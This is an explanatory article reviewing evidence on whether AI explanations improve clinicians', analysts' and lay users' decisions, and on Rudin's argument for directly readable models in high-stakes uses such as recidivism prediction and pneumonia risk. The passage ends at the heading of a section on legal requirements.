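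Explanations could have practical value if they build trust, because doctors who refuse to use an accurate model get no benefit from it. In the 2024 skin cancer study, the AI's diagnoses alone raised accuracy by about six points, so persuading sceptical doctors to consult them might do more good than any improvement in how they interpret each case. These experiments can't confirm this because they gave the advice to every participant. The argument also applies only to good models. The AI that Rainey and colleagues used was right about just 12 of 21 examinations. Radiographers' trust in it fell from 3.9 to 3.2 out of 5 during the study, and explanations that kept their trust high would have made matters worse.

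### Why some studies find a benefit

The studies disagree partly because their designs differ. Comparing results with those of unaided doctors, or running the phases in a fixed order, can make an explanation look better than it is. The kind of explanation may also matter, but using familiar concepts does not guarantee a larger gain. Explanations in dermatologists' own terms added 0.9 points in the 2024 study, about the same as the 0.8 points that SmoothGrad heatmaps added for the neurosurgeons.

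The amount of information clinicians saw may also explain why the studies' results differ. The 2024 study showed them every explanation the model produced, including low-confidence ones, and the researchers suspect that this confused them. The 2025 study showed only one explanation and found a significant benefit. In the breast cancer study, clinicians did best with the simplest version of the AI's advice.

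An experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also supports simplicity, although it compared kinds of advice rather than advice with and without explanations. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 intensive care physicians to choose treatments for difficult cases. Five specialists had already rated every option. The physicians saw either one recommended treatment, a few to consider or a few to avoid. Earlier research had suggested that less prescriptive advice would encourage independent thinking.

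| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Optimal if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, even though the recommendations were often poor. When the recommendation was bad, many of them chose a treatment close to it, for example keeping the suggested amount of fluid but changing the drugs for blood pressure. Some said the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient, while those who saw several options more often complained of confusion. A longer explanation might also take attention away from the patient, though this experiment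 didn't test that.

The model's accuracy should also affect the result. Suppose an explanation makes doctors 3 percentage points more likely to accept correct advice and 5 points more likely to accept incorrect advice about a yes-or-no diagnosis. If the model is right 90% of the time, the doctors' accuracy rises by 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2 points. If it is right 57% of the time, like the one for X-rays of arms and hands, their accuracy falls by about 0.4 points. The same explanation could therefore improve decisions in one study and worsen them in another, even if doctors respond to it the same way in both.

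Clinicians' experience was not consistently related to how much they benefited. More experienced clinicians gained slightly more from explanations in the 2024 skin cancer study, but the 2025 study found no such relationship, and in the insulin study the system mainly helped junior clinicians.

### From test cases to patients

Almost all of this evidence comes from clinicians working through test cases. Only two of the 45 studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinical settings, and Ud Din and colleagues found four among the 51 they reviewed. Most of the systems were image classifiers. Only three of the 45 studies used large language models, so we know much less about systems that explain their advice in conversation.

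Researchers can choose test cases with known answers, show the same ones to everybody and include dangerous mistakes without endangering anyone. But test cases remove much of what doctors normally rely on. The geneticists had to choose a diagnosis from a photograph even when they would ordinarily have asked for more information about the patient. More than 40% of the participants in Rainey and colleagues' study looked at the X-rays on a mobile phone.

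This could make explanations look either better or worse. Someone with only an image and an explanation may study the explanation more closely than a busy doctor would. But a doctor who can examine the patient has more ways to discover that an explanation is wrong.

The practical value of a result also depends on the mix of cases. Half of the lesions in the 2025 skin cancer study were melanomas, while most lesions dermatologists see in practice are harmless. A gain of 2.8 points in balanced accuracy could come from a 5.6-point rise in the share of melanomas recognised or in the share of harmless lesions correctly cleared. Among 1,000 lesions that include 20 melanomas, the first would mean finding about one more cancer, and the second about 55 fewer false alarms. Both would be worthwhile, but a hospital would need to know which to expect.

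The right treatment can be uncertain. The skin cancer studies could rely largely on biopsies, but the insulin and sepsis studies had to use the opinions of specialists, who may be wrong about what would have helped a patient. Ud Din and colleagues found no studies that measured whether explanations improved patients' health, or whether doctors learned over time when to trust them. To detect an effect on patients, a trial would have to be far larger than any of these experiments, because the gains in accuracy have been a few percentage points at most.

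## Why do explanations help with some decisions and mislead in others?

Explanations raised clinicians' trust in models more reliably than they improved clinicians' accuracy, and experiments outside medicine often have similar results. An explanation can make people follow a model more often without helping them recognise its mistakes.

### Following the model more often, or more selectively

Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a model that is correct on 85 of them. They follow its advice 80% of the time, whether it is correct or wrong, and otherwise choose the other option. They get 68 decisions right by following correct advice (80% of 85) and 3 by rejecting wrong advice (20% of 15), so their accuracy is 71%.

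A merely persuasive explanation might make people follow the model's advice 95% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy would rise to 81.5%, although they would accept about 14 of the model's 15 errors per 100 cases instead of 12. A more informative explanation might lead them to follow the advice 95% of the time when the model is right but only 50% of the time when it is wrong. Their accuracy would then be 88.25%, better than the model's own 85%. But if the model were right in only 40% of cases, the persuasive explanation would make decisions worse.

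| Model's accuracy | Following when it is right | Following when it is wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| 85% | 95% | 95% | 81.5% |
| 85% | 95% | 50% | 88.25% |
| 40% | 80% | 80% | 44% |
| 40% | 95% | 95% | 41% |

Write $a$ for the model's accuracy, $r$ for the rate of following when it is right and $w$ for the rate when it is wrong. People's accuracy is then

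$$a\,r+(1-a)(1-w).$$

If $r$ and $w$ both rise by one percentage point, accuracy changes by $2a-1$ points, which is a gain of 0.7 points for the better model and a loss of 0.2 points for the worse one. Persuasion alone can't make people more accurate than a model that is usually right, because at most it gets them to follow the model every time. To do better than the model, they have to reject enough bad advice to outweigh the good advice they reject. At $r=95\%$ and $a=85\%$, that means rejecting more than 28% of the model's errors.

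A rise in accuracy is weak evidence that people understood an explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies that credited explanations with better decisions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, and found that the AI alone would generally have done even better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. This pattern is common with AI advice in general. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

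In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants reported using the AI's explanations slightly more often when the AI was right (55.5% of the time) than when it was wrong (48.1%). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed predictions more often when a neutral explanation came with them, but the effect seemed to fade when the explanations became extremely persuasive.

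Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following good advice and rejecting bad advice, but in a single decision, whether the advice turns out to be good can depend on luck. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine two loan applicants with identical records who get identical advice from the AI. One repays and the other defaults, so following the advice was "appropriate" for one and "inappropriate" for the other, even though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people follow the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would. This is a fairer way to judge an individual loan officer, but luck averages out over many cases, so $r$ and $w$ are still good measures of an explanation's effect.

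### Explanations compared with stated confidence

Seeing a model's confidence can also help people decide when to trust it, and takes much less time than reading an explanation. Bansal and colleagues compared the two in a study of 1,626 people recruited online. The tasks were judging whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the average person, so people would gain little by trusting it blindly.

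When judging beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, so they combined their knowledge with the AI's. Those who also saw the most influential words highlighted reached 88%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence in any of the three tasks, even when a person rather than an algorithm wrote or selected the explanations.

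The averages combine two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, though, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, so participants saw obvious errors and learned to be wary. They also tried presenting the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with uncertain predictions less often, but they didn't become significantly more accurate, perhaps because they doubted the AI's answer without having a better one.

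*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people replaced a wrong answer from the AI with the right one. In one experiment, students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing picture from eight options. The AI answered six of the ten puzzles correctly. Students who saw a written explanation from a language model corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, and those who saw the probability of each option corrected 37.5%.

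This is only weak evidence in favor of probabilities. Each group had only 20 students, so the percentages correspond to about 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. A test across all four groups with AI support narrowly missed significance (p = .055). The two groups also received advice from different models, which could also explain the difference. Overall accuracy was 60.5% with probabilities and about 57% with written explanations, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

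In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer first and then the explanation. Seeing the answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation left accuracy little changed, at 48.8%, but raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

The result was the opposite for logic questions from the LSAT. As before, the AI answered six in ten questions correctly, and each group had 20 students.

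| What students saw | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, students followed good advice and corrected bad advice more often, and their accuracy rose well above the AI's own 60%. They still missed more than half of its errors. Probabilities helped little here because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a verbal argument directly with a verbal question, but must translate it into shapes to use it on a visual puzzle. They acknowledge that the experiments also differed in the models, the quality of the explanations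 and the spread of the probabilities, so no single difference can be identified as the cause.

### Professional fraud analysts

Students and online workers may lack the knowledge to use an explanation well. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) therefore studied three professional analysts who review online purchases for fraud. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones. Analysts review the uncertain cases, and can approve a purchase, decline it or refer it to a senior colleague.

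The researchers gave the analysts 500 real purchases under each of seven conditions. Their main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They also recorded the average time per decision, allowing ten minutes for each referral. TreeInterpreter is another feature attribution method, for models made of decision trees.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
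|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score and randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 |

The risk score made the analysts faster. Adding explanations slowed them down again without significantly changing the revenue lost, and random features did about as well as real explanations. The analysts rated the information in the random and irrelevant explanations as much poorer, but their decisions were no worse. With LIME, they said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they had only the score, but they didn't refer fewer purchases to senior colleagues.

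An earlier study of the same task by Jesus and colleagues, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), credited explanations with a significant gain in accuracy. In that experiment, half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the real review queue, and the measure counted every mistake equally. Analysts had also become less accurate when they first received the risk score, so the explanations mostly made up for that loss. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which change removed the benefit.

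Their own experiment has limits too. The results may reflect the habits of three people, and 500 purchases, about 75 of them fraudulent, are too few to detect a small benefit. The analysts also worked through the conditions in order, starting with the purchase details and ending with the fake explanations. Practice may explain some of the speed they gained with the score, but it can't easily explain why they then slowed down, because practice should have made them faster.

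### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

An analyst can't tell from a list of feature scores whether a buyer has stolen a card. If the list includes an unusual delivery address, the analyst still has to work out whether the buyer is a thief or is sending a present. Fok and Weld argue that most explanations fail to improve decisions for this reason. In their view, an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

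The main example is a maze. If an AI's only output is that there is a way out, the user must trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the route, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. People can then accept the correct answers and focus on the rest, which may improve their accuracy even if the AI is worse at mazes than they are. Similarly, a sentence from a reliable encyclopaedia lets someone check where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show whether the review is favourable, because the critic may go on to condemn the film.

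An explanation has to match the question the AI is answering. Suppose an AI is asked which of three exits is nearest, and it draws the route to the one it chose. The user can confirm that the route works but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the best route to each exit would help.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted. Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large mazes, which take much longer to solve than to check.

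Explanations that were harder to check didn't help. With the route written out as "left, up, right" and so on, people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. The 15 people who saw a route that changed colour after it crossed a wall accepted no wrong answers.

Explanations are easier to check in mazes, however. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who looked could see the error. Feature scores don't reveal errors this way. A model may refuse a good borrower for reasons that look sensible or a bad one for reasons that look silly, and a user who judges the decision by the reasons will be wrong in both cases. Whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime also depends on events that haven't happened yet, so no explanation can verify the prediction. An explanation might still expose a serious flaw, such as a cancer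 diagnosis that relies on a mark outside the lung, although people often fail to recognise such flaws in heatmaps.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. People and AI together outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in all five cases where the explanation allowed checking. They did so in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people using the AI did as well without the explanation. But Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. They classed the arguments about LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' study, which they had both worked on, as not allowing checking. Cohen and colleagues later found a large benefit from a language model's arguments about the same kind of question. Perhaps those arguments were easier to check than the earlier ones, which were at most two sentences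 long. To test the theory properly, researchers need to measure the effort of checking before they look at the decisions, or vary it deliberately, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did.

If the theory is right, an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful to the model. Similarly, a mathematician may guess a result by intuition and prove it afterwards. The proof doesn't describe how the mathematician reached the result, but readers can still use it to check that the result is true. An engineer looking for a fault in the model needs a faithful explanation, and Fok and Weld limit their claim to people deciding individual cases.

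### Higher stakes and greater effort

People may also fail to check an AI's answer because checking isn't worth the trouble. If so, we would expect them to be more careful when more depends on the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people one cent for each correct answer in one half of an experiment and 50 cents in the other half. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate, with or without an explanation.

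*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports other experiments on advice without explanations. Putting money at stake made people ask for AI advice less often, and made those who received advice answer correctly more often. But it hardly restored their willingness to admit ignorance. With money at stake, people declined to answer 39% of the time without advice and only 7% of the time with it.

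*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that people accepted more of an AI's wrong answers when the stakes were higher, even though they took longer over each decision. Fifty-two participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of imaginary creatures, with recommendations from an AI that was right about 70% of the time. Those in the high-stakes group could lose a larger bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening.

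This may be because someone who works harder at a maze will eventually know whether the route is right, while looking longer at an ambiguous picture may only increase their doubt. Johnson suggests that people who can't confirm their own judgement may defer to the AI under pressure. If so, high stakes will make doctors and lenders more careful but no better at spotting errors, unless they have a way to check. The experiment was small, and the bonus depended on overall performance rather than each decision, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

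Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures led participants to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so both $w$ and $r$ in the formula fell. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to choose explanations by asking users which they prefer.

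### How repeated use changes the result

A fraud analyst may see thousands of explanations in a year, and may either learn when to trust them or stop reading them. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments last a single session, so they can't show whether an effect persists. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

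Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of advice at a given time into two parts. The immediate effect is the difference it makes to someone who receives it for the first time. The habituation effect is the further difference made by having received it all along. If advice raises accuracy by 6 points at first and habituation later lowers it by 4, the lasting benefit is 2 points, but a short experiment would find a benefit close to 6. They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who lose the advice after long use with people who never had it. A negative value means that the former users' own judgement has deteriorated.

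Many trials show advice on some of a person's cases and withhold it on others, which can change how the person uses the advice. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received a risk score for defendants with even case numbers and none for the rest. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might give little weight to a score that is available only half the time. The trial would then underestimate how much the score would influence decisions if the court used it for everyone. A judge might also follow the score less after seeing it make mistakes, or after it has flagged more people as high-risk than the judge can act on. These are models of how judges might behave. The trial's researchers tested for such carry-over between cases and found none, but acknowledged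 that their test might have missed it.

Wang and Baiocchi's formulas give the size of the possible error. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, and people who see its advice on every case become 20 percentage points more likely to follow it than newcomers are. In a long trial that shows advice on a random half of cases, they become only about 10 points more likely. Each 1-point increase in following raises accuracy by $2a-1=0.7$ points, where $a$ is the model's accuracy, so the trial underestimates the benefit by about 7 points. If people instead follow the model less as they see its errors, the trial overestimates the benefit, because they see fewer errors than they would in regular use.

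The effect of explanations may change as people get used to them. In a study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts made slower decisions with SHAP explanations, which they saw first, than with random explanations near the end. The researchers suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then. A shorter experiment would not have shown this change, and in a longer one the explanations might have stopped slowing the analysts down.

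Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning people instead of cases. Some people always receive the advice, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Researchers can then estimate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects separately. But in simulations with the same 20-point rise in following, this design estimated the overall benefit more accurately than randomising by case only when it had at least about 175 decision-makers, and few employers have that many fraud analysts.

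## Should high-stakes decisions use models that people can read directly?

Lenders and hospitals could avoid many of these problems by using models that need no separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that they should, because post hoc explanations are unreliable and an equally accurate readable model often exists.

### Rudin's argument

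The first premise is that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model. If it agreed with the model everywhere, it would be a readable version of the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90% of a model's predictions is wrong about one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether it is wrong about them. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while using different features. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race, so an explanation that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, even though the model never uses race.

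This premise is too strong for some explanations. The statement "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" can be exactly true without describing the rest of the model. Rudin objects to such counterfactuals because the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person.

The second premise is that readable models can often be as accurate as opaque ones, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income. Many different models may predict about equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect, and a large enough group of them probably includes a simple one. This is a reason to expect accurate readable models, but it doesn't prove that one exists for any given task.

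The third premise is that readable models expose errors, which people can then correct. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team find and fix problems in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

### A short rule list compared with COMPAS

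Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The alternative is a list of three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for all other defendants.

An algorithm called CORELS learns such lists from data by finding the one that minimises

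$$\text{share of cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda=0.005$, a list includes an extra rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least half a percentage point. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that these lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of defendants on average and COMPAS for 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between test sets.

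This comparison is weaker evidence for the second premise than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it, so the result mostly shows that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate. CORELS also learned its rules from the Florida dataset that supplied the test cases. But Rudin cites other studies in which complex machine learning methods predicted rearrest no better than simple ones.

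The short list has practical advantages too. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information about each defendant. If clerks get each item wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record ($1-0.99^{130}$). Defendants can more easily check their age and number of prior offences. Anyone can also see that the list predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, and object to that.

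But reading the list doesn't reveal everything that matters. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted rearrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones. CORELS's three rules don't mention race, so researchers had to count the errors to find this out.

### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a readable model exposing a dangerous error. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a simpler system trained on the same data produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying.

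The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, so they chose logistic regression instead. On one of the study's datasets, logistic regression predicted deaths less well, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.77 compared with 0.86 for the neural network. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

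Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

$$\text{risk score}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

A doctor can look at each curve on a graph. For example, a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the score, and one point raises a 10% risk of death to about 23%. The table gives the AUC for this dataset of 14,199 patients and for a second task with almost 300,000 patients.

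| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models did about as well as the black boxes. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again and suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered risk, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can set such a term to zero or redraw its graph. The readmission model is much harder to inspect because it has more than 4,000 terms.

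An engineer could also have found the asthma problem in a neural network by changing the input and rerunning the network, but only if they thought to run that check. Anyone who read the rule-based model could see the rule about asthma.

### Readable models still describe associations

The additive model correctly describes which patients died under the care they received. In slides for the talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that it is therefore a good model for a health insurer, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The curves are the same for both uses, so a doctor can't tell which ones to repair just by reading them. The doctor also needs to know how hospitals treat patients.

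The repair is partly guesswork. Few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment, so the data can't show how much asthma would raise the risk for patients sent home. Deleting the asthma feature and retraining may not help, because the curves for correlated features would change. Wheezing, for example, might then appear to protect patients.

### How much accuracy readable models lose

Studies of tabular data (rows and columns, such as loan records) mostly find that models people can read directly perform slightly worse than other models. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

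A larger benchmark did find that directly readable models were less accurate. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. For each model, it reports how much lower the best method's error was, as a percentage averaged over the datasets. The explainable boosting machine is a version of Caruana's additive model. The last column shows what these gaps would mean on a task where the best method had an AUC of 0.850.

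| Tuned model | Average gap to the best method | AUC in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (many decision trees) | 7.8% | 0.837 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 15.0% | 0.824 |
| Linear model | 31.4% | 0.781 |

The additive model performs slightly worse than the less readable models, and the linear model performs much worse. The gap may have grown since the benchmark was run. Models pretrained on many tables did especially well on its smaller datasets, and *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists several newer models of this kind. But Erickson and colleagues used each dataset as it was, so the benchmark can't test Rudin's claim that readable models help people improve the data.

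Some accurate additive models are barely readable. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built one that ranked in the top third of more than 30 models on 300 datasets. In a separate test on 40 datasets, it lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading black box, on kinds of cases missing from the training data. That matters for a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data. But the model includes a term for every pair of features, which would mean 1,035 pairs for the 46 pneumonia features, compared with the ten that Caruana and colleagues used.

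Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that even the individual graphs in accurate additive models are often too irregular to check against what experts know. Koike's simpler version restricts the joint effect of each pair of features to a smooth bump. On six datasets, it was as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. Readable models therefore also involve a trade-off between accuracy and readability, and a lender that calls its model "additive" hasn't yet shown that anyone can read it.

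Developers may also have to try several methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, which includes decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Methods that search for very simple models also took much longer to train. Rudin accepts that readable models take more work, but considers the effort worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences.

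Rudin discusses two possible rules. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The other would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The second seems easier to defend on this evidence, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies between tasks and someone has to decide whether the loss matters.

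### Images, text and concept-based models

The case for readable models is much weaker for images and text. One pixel of an X-ray means nothing by itself, so nobody could diagnose pneumonia with a short list of rules about pixels. Nor can a rule list converse with a patient as a large language model can. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep neural networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, and that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features.

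Concept bottleneck models, which base their output on concepts that experts chose, are a compromise. A neural network might estimate whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs or a narrowed joint, and the diagnosis would depend only on those estimates. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that estimate and get a new diagnosis.

Rudin describes a related design that compares parts of an image with typical parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the explanation is part of the computation. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

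In both designs, people can read only the last step. A deep network still determines whether the X-ray contains a bone spur or whether two throats are similar, possibly for reasons no doctor would accept. The concept estimates can also carry hidden information, a problem that researchers call leakage. Suppose the network gives bone spurs a probability of 0.10 for healthy knees from one hospital and 0.12 for healthy knees from another. A doctor would read both as "no bone spur", but the last step could use the difference to identify the hospital. Rounding the estimates to yes or no removes this signal but may reduce accuracy. Concept bottlenecks also need experts to label many images, and they can't use evidence that the experts left off the list.

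### Do people notice a clear model's mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readable models help ordinary users. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. The model had either two or eight features, and participants saw either its formula or only the inputs and the prediction. The models made practically the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the models.

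People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its advice more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though everyone would have done better on typical flats by copying the model.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The third experiment showed no such difference, perhaps because participants had already estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth, the difference returned but largely disappeared when a message warned participants that the flat was unusual. This suggests that the formula had distracted people from the flat itself.

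The participants were members of the public working on one task with one kind of model, so doctors or loan officers might do better. The researchers did benefit from the formula. They used its large weight on bathrooms to work out where the model would fail, and designed the unusual flats accordingly. Caruana and colleagues likewise found the asthma problem by studying the whole model rather than one patient's prediction. Readable models may therefore help experts who examine them before deployment more than people who use them for individual decisions.

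### Testing instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations, but in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* they argue that rigorous testing, on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

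Supporters of this position often compare models with drugs. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it works, because trials show that it helps. A convincing mechanism does not guarantee that a drug helps. In the 1980s, doctors gave some patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The treatment made sense in theory, but a trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

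But a drug trial assigns treatments at random and measures what happens to patients, while most tests of models compare predictions with old records. The pneumonia network would have passed such a test, because the patients with asthma in the test data, like those in the training data, had received intensive care. A randomised trial of admission decisions could have revealed the problem, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home untreated. To replace explanation, testing has to resemble a drug trial more than a benchmark, and someone should look for dangerous patterns in the model before the testing starts.

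Tests also miss rare failures. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in 3,000 cases, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is much greater for small groups. Caruana and colleagues worried that a network might also underestimate the risk for pregnant women, if hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If one patient in 200 is pregnant, the 3,000 cases include about 15 pregnant women, and even with no mistakes among them, the true rate for pregnant women could be as high as 18%. Testers can recruit more patients from a particular group, but they have to know which group to choose. A readable model can suggest where to look, as it did for the flats with too many bathrooms.

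Another reply is that people affected by a decision can't learn the reasons for it from test results. Suppose a lender's model is right 95% of the time but refuses an applicant because a credit agency has recorded someone else's debt under their name. Knowing the model's accuracy doesn't help the applicant discover the error. If the model were a short list of rules, they could see that the debt caused the refusal and dispute the record. A lender with a black box could get some of the same information by rerunning the model without the debt, but the applicant would depend on the lender to run that check and report the result honestly.

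## What do laws and regulators require of explanations?

Laws in the European Union and the United States require many lenders to tell applicants why they were refused, and separate rules cover banks' internal checks, medical software and aircraft. Several of these rules require accurate explanations, but none sets a measurable threshold for faithfulness or reliability.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

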